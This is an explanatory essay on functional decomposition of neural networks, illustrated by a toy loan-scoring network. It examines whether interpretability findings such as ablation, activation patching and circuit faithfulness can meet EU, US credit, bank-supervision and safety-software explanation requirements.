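# Functional decomposition of neural networks and legal accountability

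## Neural networks, their parts and a refused loan

Functional decomposition means dividing a trained neural network into parts and working out what each part does. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple calculations. Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use these programs when they make decisions about people. Several legal systems require the decision-maker to explain the outcome to the person affected, or to let an authority inspect the system. It is not obvious that findings from mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes networks apart, would meet these legal requirements, even though its researchers seem the natural people to supply the explanation.

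### What a network computes

Suppose a lender runs a small neural network on every loan application. The network takes four inputs: the applicant's yearly income, number of missed payments, years at their current address, and postcode. One applicant earns 28,000 a year, has missed three payments, and has lived at her current address for one year. Her score is below the lender's cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan.

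The basic unit of the network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. Without replacing negative totals with zero, or some similar step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network could do no more than a printed points table.

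Shrunk until it fits on a page, and with weights invented for the purpose, the lender's network has two neurons and an output:

- Neuron A = 0.5 × income (in tens of thousands) + 0.4 × years at address − 0.6
- Neuron B = 0.6 × missed payments + postcode value
- Score = A − B + 0.5, and the lender lends if the score is above zero

Training assigns each postcode its own number because a postcode is not a quantity. The number for the applicant's postcode is 0.5. For her, the value of neuron A is 1.2, the value of neuron B is 2.3, and the score is −0.6.

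An analyst studies the network and reports that one stage estimates income stability (neuron A), a second estimates repayment risk (neuron B) and a third combines them. In a working system each stage might contain hundreds of neurons, but the report would read the same. The analyst chose these names, which appear nowhere in the arithmetic. Neuron A would give a high value to someone with a large but very irregular income who had never moved house.

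Nobody at the lender would have written the weights of a real network of this kind. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual case, in which the designers set the rules of training and the behaviour emerges from billions of small adjustments to the weights. For a credit model, training means running past customers' data through the network, comparing each score with what the customer went on to do, slightly adjusting every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this many times. The designers choose the data, the layers and the definition of an error. They don't write a rule about postcodes, but the network may well learn one.

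Real credit models of this kind are far bigger. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions about more than 100 million people in a single market. The team trained it on 203 million records, each labeled with whether the customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later. Its larger version has about 330 million adjustable numbers.

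Nubank's model is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or, at Nubank, pieces of a customer's transaction history) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Ordinary layers of neurons update the list at each position separately, while attention heads carry information between positions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, distinguish the weights that determine which earlier positions a head draws on from the weights that determine what it copies from them. Nubank's model has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still study, has 144 (*MechRL*, 2026).

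### Interfering with a part

A component is any part of the network that an analyst chooses to study, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a group of weights. Recording a component's activation shows when it is high or low, but not whether the rest of the network uses the component. To test that, researchers alter the component and see whether the output changes.

The blunter way to interfere is ablation, which removes or neutralises the component. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the common versions, including zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zero, and mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. If the analyst sets the repayment-risk neuron to zero for the refused applicant, her score rises from −0.6 to 1.7 and she gets the loan. Setting the income-stability neuron to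 zero instead lowers her score to −1.8, and she is still refused.

Zero ablation, which sets income stability to zero, suggests that it did not contribute to the refusal. But zero is an odd value to choose, since it describes a person with no stability. Mean ablation uses the average across past applicants instead. Suppose the averages are 2.0 for stability and 0.9 for risk. With stability at its average, the score becomes 0.2 and the lender approves the loan, which suggests that her income stability did contribute to the refusal. The two methods give different answers even though neither contains an error.

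Activation patching is a more delicate method. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, saves a component's activation from one run, and writes it over the same component's activation in the other. The technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of a language model that completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". If the analyst copies in the right activation from a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", which shows that the activation was enough, in that setting, to produce the other answer.

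A second loan applicant has the same income, two years at the same address, one missed payment and a postcode value of 0.2. This person's stability comes to 1.6, the risk to 0.8 and the score to 1.3, so the lender approves the loan. The table shows, next to the ablations, what happens when the analyst copies each value into the refused applicant's run.

| Intervention on the refused applicant's run | Stability | Risk | Score | Outcome |
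|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Set risk to zero | 1.2 | 0 | 1.7 | Lend |
| Set stability to zero | 0 | 2.3 | −1.8 | Refuse |
| Set risk to the average | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Lend |
| Set stability to the average | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 | Lend |
| Copy risk from the approved applicant | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Lend |
| Copy stability from the approved applicant | 1.6 | 2.3 | −0.2 | Refuse |

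Patching indicates that the repayment-risk stage accounts for the difference between the two applicants. It doesn't show whether the missed payments or the postcode raised that stage's output, which is presumably the first thing the refused applicant would want to know. The analyst can find out by changing the refused applicant's inputs one at a time, which requires no knowledge of the network's stages. With one missed payment instead of three, her score would be 0.6. With the other applicant's postcode, it would be −0.3, so the missed payments were decisive in her case.

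Real experiments have the same form with larger numbers. Cirillo and colleagues gave a sound-classifying network a recording of rain and replaced the output of one module in its first block with that module's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Replacing the output of the matching module in the second or third block alone also changed the answer. An analyst who tested only one of these modules could have accurately reported its effect and named it as the module responsible, without discovering that the other two could also change the answer.

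### Circuits, features and faithfulness

Components rarely act alone. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, on the analyst's account, carries out one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found an unusually clear one in a small model trained on Python code, where a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head ten layers later uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, but its performance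 collapsed when they ablated the circuit and left the rest intact.

This has the same form as the loan analyst's report, with one stage that detects, one that classifies and one that combines the two, and here the evidence for the labels is about as strong as such evidence gets. To get it, Gao and colleagues forced most of the model's weights to zero during training so that the model would be readable, and they picked tasks with one right answer. Even then, interpreting each circuit by hand took roughly one researcher's working day.

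A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input. The activity of two neurons at any moment can be plotted as a point on a plane, and a feature might be the diagonal along which both neurons' activity rises together. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

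An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness per input, as accurately representing how the model behaves on that input. For circuits, researchers score faithfulness numerically. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two scores. Faithfulness measures how much of the network's result remains when only the circuit keeps its real activations and everything else is set to its average. Completeness measures how much remains when the circuit is set to its average and everything else keeps its real activations. On both scores, 0 corresponds to a network with every component set to its average. A perfect circuit therefore scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

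We can test the claim that the repayment-risk stage explains the refusal in this way. The score is 1.6 when both neurons are set to their averages, 0.2 when the risk neuron keeps its actual value and the stability neuron is set to its average, and −0.6 in the unmodified network.

Faithfulness = (0.2 − 1.6) / (−0.6 − 1.6) = 0.64

Completeness = (0.8 − 1.6) / (−0.6 − 1.6) = 0.36

So the risk stage accounts for a bit under two thirds of the distance between an average applicant's score and hers. Adding the stability stage brings the figures to 1 and 0, because the circuit is now the whole network. The calculation doesn't use the analyst's labels, so renaming "income stability" as "tendency to stay put" would leave every figure the same, and a wrong description can have a perfect faithfulness score. There are also other ways to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that well-known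 measures for a related kind of explanation, which ranks a model's inputs by importance, can put the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### An account that somebody owes

"Accountability" often means little more than decent behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European government, Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars of algorithms have since borrowed this definition. *Accountability Capture* (2025), for example, uses it to identify who owes an account of an algorithmic system and to whom.

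Legally meaningful accountability has three elements: someone owes an account of the decision, the account can be checked and contested, and consequences can follow. In the loan case the lender owes the account, since a network cannot owe anyone anything. The applicant might learn that the lender counted three missed payments, and contest this by showing that two of them were the bank's own error. Her score should have been 0.6, so the lender should have lent. Consequences could be a fresh decision, a fine or damages. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely volunteering information. Openness on its own also falls short of his definition, because material an organisation publishes may never come before anyone with the job of examining it.

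Explaining a system is likewise only part of accounting for it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language models and criticises the literature for repeatedly treating explainability and accountability as the same thing. It calls explainability without accountability "description without judgement". Bovens requires the actor to justify as well as explain. The analyst's report is open to the same criticism because it explains how neuron B adds up missed payments and a postcode value, but not whether a lender ought to count a person's postcode against them.

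People are nevertheless proposing official uses for findings about a network's components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a source of the technical content for documentation required by the European Union's AI Act, but argues that the evidence is not yet good enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the researcher as the user of circuit-level work and rates that work "not yet a compliance instrument". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises a more basic worry, that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

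But if the loan analyst has done the work well and the three stages really exist, can the lender give the report to the applicant, a supervisor or a court as the explanation it owes them? The applicant would have to find something in it that she could correct or dispute. A supervisor would want to repeat the tests on thousands of other applicants, and a court may have to choose between this analyst and another who divided the same network differently.

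## What the person affected must be told

What the lender must tell the refused applicant depends on where she lives and, in Europe, on whether a human had any part in the decision. In the European Union, she could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, or on a newer right in the AI Act. In the United States, she could rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

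### The logic involved

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right covers at least the decisions that Article 22 regulates, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Article 22 allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

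The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this information has to contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the rating. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to say more than it already had.

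The company had already given her a short, easy-to-follow explanation, which consisted of a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that later referred the case, this information indicated that she had very good credit, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

The customer won in 2019 but got no further information, because the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had said enough. She challenged that decision too, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule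 had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

The Court of Justice relied partly on a comparison of GDPR translations to set a standard that differs from what an engineer would ask for. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles". The person affected can therefore demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using her personal data to reach the result.

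Paragraphs 59 to 62 of the judgment set out what the duty requires. A company cannot discharge it by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the processing, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let the person understand which of her personal data the company used, however complex the processing is. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how the company used them. For a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court gave this as one acceptable form of explanation, so a national court may still require more.

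The standard follows from the explanation's main purpose, which the Court thinks is to let the person use her Article 22 rights. She can't contest a decision if she doesn't understand the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is clear but false, so the explanation has to be what interpretability researchers call faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weights was simple, but the Court held that if the rating used against the customer did not match that account, the company has to explain the procedure that produced the rating.

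Suppose the lender is in the EU and its decision is fully automated. The network's three lines of arithmetic would fit in a letter, and the applicant could check her −0.6 by hand, but those lines alone would give her only a formula. The analyst's report is no better as an explanation, because it describes the steps (estimate stability, estimate risk, combine them) without mentioning missed payments or postcodes. The applicant can't tell from it which of her data the lender used.

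In a better answer, the lender would tell her that it used her income, her missed payments, her years at her address and her postcode. It would also tell her that she would have got the loan if she had missed one payment instead of three, or earned more than 40,000 a year, or lived at her address for more than two and a half years. The lender can work out each of these figures by changing one input at a time. It would help her to know before starting a dispute that correcting one wrong entry would not be enough, because with two missed payments her score would be exactly zero, which is still a refusal.

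The weakness of this answer is that the lender picks the variations. The answer mentions her postcode but not that it counted against her, which a lender may well prefer not to disclose. A national court could reasonably ask the lender to add that the approved applicant's postcode would have brought her closer to the cut-off without getting her the loan.

A company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court found that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority or court might therefore still examine a formula, or an analysis of the network's components, even though it would be wrong to send that material to the applicant.

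### When a person signs the refusal

Many lenders have an employee look at the score before anyone refuses a loan. If that review is genuine, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing, and the applicant's claim under Article 15(1)(h) becomes doubtful. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions of this kind as well. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which sets these conditions:

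- A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, has taken a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that this harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

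If all these conditions are met, she has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. An applicant refused by the network alone would therefore probably have to rely on the GDPR.

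Annex III includes systems for recruiting staff, grading students and judging people's creditworthiness, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) notes that this year's amendments left its substance unchanged. It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Under the amended Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless an exception postpones a provision, and none of the exceptions mentions Article 86, so on a plain reading the right is already in force.

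Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that class Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A lender that refuses an applicant today could argue that the right exists but does not yet cover any system. The applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the drafters could have postponed Article 86 too. The lender's argument looks somewhat stronger, because the article requires the system to be both listed and high-risk.

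Article 111(2) could keep the right from applying for longer. For high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds operators only if the design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that if one unit is lawfully on the market in time, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A bank that started using a credit model in November 2027 and never changed its design might never owe an explanation under Article 86. But banks do retrain their models, and it isn't clear whether retraining on newer customers counts as a significant design change.

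Suppose the right applies, and a loan officer saw the applicant's score of −0.6, read her file and turned her down. To explain the system's role, the lender would have to tell her that a network scored her application below the cut-off and how officers use such a score. If they almost never overrule a low score, that is probably the most important thing she could learn. The system's role is its place in a procedure that includes people, so the analyst's report, which describes the inside of the network, contains none of this.

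"Main elements of the decision" is vaguer, but the explanation must be "meaningful", a word the GDPR also uses, and a court would probably draw on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to interpret it. Under that approach, the lender should name the missed payments. An analyst might propose "high repayment risk" as a main element, but that nearly restates the refusal.

### Principal reasons

American law is more specific about what the letter must contain but requires less. The rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the ECOA. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* prints the relevant section with official comments. A lender that turns down a completed application has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can get them if she asks within 60 days.

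The statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she fell short of the qualifying score. If the lender used a scoring system, the official comments require that the reasons relate only to factors the system actually scored, and that the lender leave out no factor that was a principal reason. The lender must name the true factor even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The Bureau's example is the age of her car. The comments don't fix the number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help her.

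The lender also "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The American notice therefore need not include the explanation of how and why that a component analysis would supply.

The refused applicant's notice should certainly list missed payments. Her score is 1.9 below the approved applicant's, and missed payments account for 1.2 of the difference, length of residence for 0.4 and postcode for 0.3. Length of residence and postcode may also be principal reasons, depending on which method the lender uses to select principal reasons. The official comments allow more than one method. If postcode is selected, the lender must list it on the notice, even if doing so is awkward.

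The lender should not give "repayment risk" as a reason. The Bureau's examples are facts such as length of residence, delinquent debts and bankruptcy, which the applicant can look up and dispute. The lender might object that the system did score repayment risk, because neuron B has a value, but the applicant has no independent record of that value. The label would also merge the missed payments with the postcode and let the lender avoid naming either.

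The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons for those decisions, and that failing to understand one's own methods is no defence. A footnote discussed the tools that lenders run on a finished model to estimate which inputs mattered. The Bureau warned that these tools only approximate the model and that the lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

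In a second circular in September 2023, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI may rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons don't accurately describe the refusal. The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023) that the Bureau had contradicted existing law, created uncertainty and consulted nobody. The first objection is hard to accept on the checklist, because the 2022 circular had already quoted an official comment under which a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason on the form if that wasn't the factor it used.

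Neither circular is in force, because the Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau gave the same reasons for withdrawing all of them. It now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and it sees no reliance on the old guidance that would justify keeping it. The Bureau also complained that many of the documents had strayed from the statutes, but it did not single out the circulars on credit refusals, and it called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

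The duty to give specific reasons survives the withdrawal of the circulars because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The official comments about factors actually scored also remain in place, and NCLC explains that consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation. But the Bureau announced in the withdrawal notice that it would enforce only where a statute requires it to, so violations are less likely to have consequences, and an applicant given inadequate reasons may have to sue.

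The Bureau has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The main changes, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, restrict special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and remove the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Cooley's longer account, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), includes no change to adverse action notices.

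The amendment does affect what the applicant can do with a notice. Suppose the network's numbers for postcodes happen to follow the ethnic make-up of each area. In the Bureau's current view, the ECOA prohibits this only if someone designed or applied the postcode factor as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. The lender would still have to disclose the postcode if it was a principal reason. Cooley points out that state lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on unequal results.

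### Facts about the applicant and parts of the model

All of these duties require an explanation in terms of the person's data or the factors in the decision. Colorado has taken the same approach. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January, banks there will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes.

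In paragraph 57 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court recognised a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" in the decision. A lawyer who wanted to bring components into the explanation would probably begin with this phrase, but it refers to the automated decision-making as a whole, and two paragraphs later the Court rejected a detailed description of all its steps. The phrase does support the demand for accuracy. The lender has to know enough about its system to be sure that the reasons it gives are the real ones, and that knowledge could come partly from inside the network.

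The official comments on Regulation B use the word "component" to mean a stage in a lender's assessment. Some lenders score an application first and then have an employee assess it. In that case, the comments require the reasons for a refusal to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passed the scoring and the employee refused her, the lender must give the employee's reasons, even if the scoring system had considered the same factors. The reasons are still factors within a stage, and nothing in the comments treats neuron B as a stage that an applicant can fail.

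This is harder than the loan example suggests, because the inputs in that example already have names. A lender whose model works from transaction histories, as Nubank's does, could truthfully tell a customer that it used her transactions, but that wouldn't explain the decision to her. The lender could vary the transactions to see what changes the result, but there may be hundreds of them, and perhaps no single one matters. Regulation B requires a specific factor, and here the factor might be a pattern that nobody at the lender defined, such as cash withdrawals in the days before payday.

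In such a case, a feature that researchers find inside the network could be a clue to the reason. The lender would still have to turn the clue into a statement about the customer's account, then confirm that the statement is true and that the pattern it describes lowered her score. If the lender can't do this, then on the reasoning of the withdrawn 2022 circular, it shouldn't be using the model to refuse people.

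## What regulators, supervisors and courts ask to see

Supervisors employ people who can read a formula or an analysis of a network's components, though neither belongs in a letter to a refused applicant. If findings about components have an official use, it is most likely in the rules on what experts may demand.

### The technical file

The AI Act places most duties on a system's provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. A lender that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. The main rules for an inspection are in *Article 11*, *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 74* and *Annex IV* of the amended Act.

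Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write its technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and must keep it up to date. The documentation must show national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some products, that the system complies with the Act. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which smaller companies may supply on a simplified form. The table lists the Annex IV points that come closest to an explanation of the system, with what the lender might write under each.

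| Annex IV | What the provider must describe | The lender's possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | General logic, key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, relevance of the parameters | The network predicts repayment. Training reduced its errors on past customers. The designers included postcode because it improved the predictions. |
| 2(c) | How the software components feed into each other | The application form supplies four inputs, the network returns a score, and another program compares the score with the cut-off. |
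| 2(e) | Human oversight, including technical help with interpreting the output | Loan officers see the score, its distance from the cut-off and the inputs that affected it most. |
| 2(g) | Tests, measures of accuracy, possible discriminatory effects, signed and dated reports | Error rates on customers outside the training data, in total and by group. |

An authority is more likely to read "relevance of the different parameters" in point 2(b) as referring to the inputs and settings that the designers chose than to the network's individual weights. The phrase appears in a list of design matters, nobody designs individual weights, and a duty to justify each one would be absurd. The wording could still cause confusion, because engineers call a network's weights and constants its parameters.

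Software components, in the ordinary sense, are whole programs and modules, so the description required by point 2(c) would list the lender's network as a single entry and would not mention neuron B.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and known risks, but need only describe the system's means of explaining its output "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too readily, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools. The article does not require any particular tool.

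A loan officer looking at a score of −0.6 needs to know how often people with such scores fail to repay, and whether the score is less reliable for some kinds of applicant. The lender can learn both from past results without examining the inside of the network.

Article 74 gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data. For a regulated lender, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. To get access to source code, the authority must make a reasoned request and must first have found that tests based on the data and documentation are not enough. These rules suit conventional software better than neural networks. The lender's source code would be a few lines that multiply and add, while everything the network learned is in its weights, which Article 74 doesn't mention. A supervisor who wanted to repeat an ablation would need the weights and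 might have to argue about which legal power covers them.

The AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, has a broader power. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets it order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. The power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office could plausibly use it to request a component analysis, although the Act doesn't require companies to have one ready.

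The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products such as medical devices. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* includes aviation equipment in the 2028 group, but most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, so Annex IV will not bind their makers unless aviation rules adopt something equivalent.

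The Commission may amend Annex IV to keep up with technical progress, so it could add evidence about a network's components to the annex's list without new legislation. July's amendment did not change that list.

### What American bank examiners look for

US bank supervisors' approach to models is older and less formal than the AI Act. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance they had used in various forms since 2011. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

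SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which produces material such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The lender's small network is neither, so the guidance covers it. A model like Nubank's shares its design with language models but predicts late payments, so it is probably covered too.

On design, the agencies recommend that developers start with a clear statement of the model's purpose, then choose data, methods and tests to fit it. Developers should test the model on cases from outside the training sample and from other periods. The bank should document its main modelling choices, assumptions and data selection, and the people who use the model should understand its limitations.

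Under SR 26-2, a bank validates a model by examining whether it is conceptually sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it throughout its use. The agencies accept that a theoretical justification of conceptual soundness may not be practical for every model, and they suggest "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as alternatives. An analysis of circuits could count as an interpretability measure, but so could a simple ranking of inputs. A bank that instead compares its network with an older scorecard may never examine the network's internal workings.

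A lender can only partly compare a model's outputs with outcomes, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A component analysis can't supply those missing outcomes, but it could help with what the agencies call effective challenge, in which independent experts with enough authority to force changes criticise the model. An expert who found that neuron B adds a postcode value to missed payments could ask the developers to justify that, or to remove the postcode and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

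The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance, although they may act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

In the same bulletin, the agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Since October, the OCC (2026) has given its examiners a separate framework for those systems, including their use in credit decisions. The framework calls them "super intelligence", the term an executive order of 2 October adopted for AI. It ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of a failure and to how much freedom the system has, rather than to its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore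 deserve more attention than an advanced one that drafts internal documents.

Regulators elsewhere have also begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks.

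### Software with a requirement behind every unit

In some industries, regulators expect a justification for each part of a program. These parts are pieces of code that people wrote for a stated purpose.

Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, developers divide a program into items and then into units, which they don't divide any further. In the 2015 version, the strictest of three classes covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. For each unit in that class, the maker must write a detailed design and check that the design fits the architecture, which has to implement the written requirements. The maker also links each hazard to the software that could cause it, the safeguard against it and the test of that safeguard. For a drug pump, an inspector could start from the hazard "overdose", find the unit that caps the dose, read why it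 exists and see the test results.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, is strictest for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers of such software must trace every piece of source code to a detailed requirement, and that requirement to a more general one. They write tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests exercised. If the tests miss a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

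The lender's network would easily pass the code-coverage part of this. Suppose both neurons use the same routine for replacing negative totals with zero. Testing the network on the refused applicant's data would run every ordinary line and produce a refusal. A second test applicant might have an income of 10,000, no years at the current address, no missed payments and a postcode value of 0.2. Neuron A's total is then −0.1, which the routine replaces with zero, and the score is 0.3, so the lender lends. These two tests cover every branch of the code but show almost nothing about whether its decisions are good.

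Tracing fails for a related reason. A line of code that caps a dose exists because someone wanted a cap, but neuron B multiplies missed payments by 0.6 only because training produced that number. The requirement to predict repayment applies to the whole network and does not specify a neuron that does what neuron B does.

An analyst could write a requirement afterwards, such as "this neuron shall rise with missed payments". Neuron B would pass, but the requirement wouldn't explain the postcode value. A developer who follows DO-178C would have to justify that extra behaviour or remove it. Removing it raises the refused applicant's score from −0.6 to −0.1 and changes other people's scores by different amounts, so the lender would probably need to retrain the network. After retraining, missed payments might affect the score mainly through neuron A, and the analyst would have to start again.

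Aviation regulators have responded by moving the requirements from the parts to the data, the training process and the behaviour of the whole network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this approach learning assurance and described it in a 2024 concept paper. It made a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Under learning assurance, developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, set requirements for the data and for performance, and show that the trained network still performs well on new cases within those conditions. In the concept paper, EASA also calls for explanations suited to engineers and accident investigators, who would have more use for component findings than pilots. Under the July regulation, EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

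Medical regulators have taken a similar approach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks makers to describe the model and its data, report performance on independent data and across groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor the device. Makers can also get advance approval for specified kinds of retraining. IEC 62304 remains relevant to the hand-written software around the network.

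Regulators expect a justification for every component of conventional safety software at the stricter levels, but not for the learned parts of a neural network. Documents such as Annex IV and SR 26-2 require or recommend reasons for the choices people made and evidence of how the whole system performs. A component analysis may help a provider produce that evidence, but these regulators don't treat it as a condition of approval.

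### Disclosure and experts in court

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The applicant who was refused a loan can't claim under it, because a refusal is none of these harms. A patient could claim if a network inside a drug pump miscalculated a dose and injured her.

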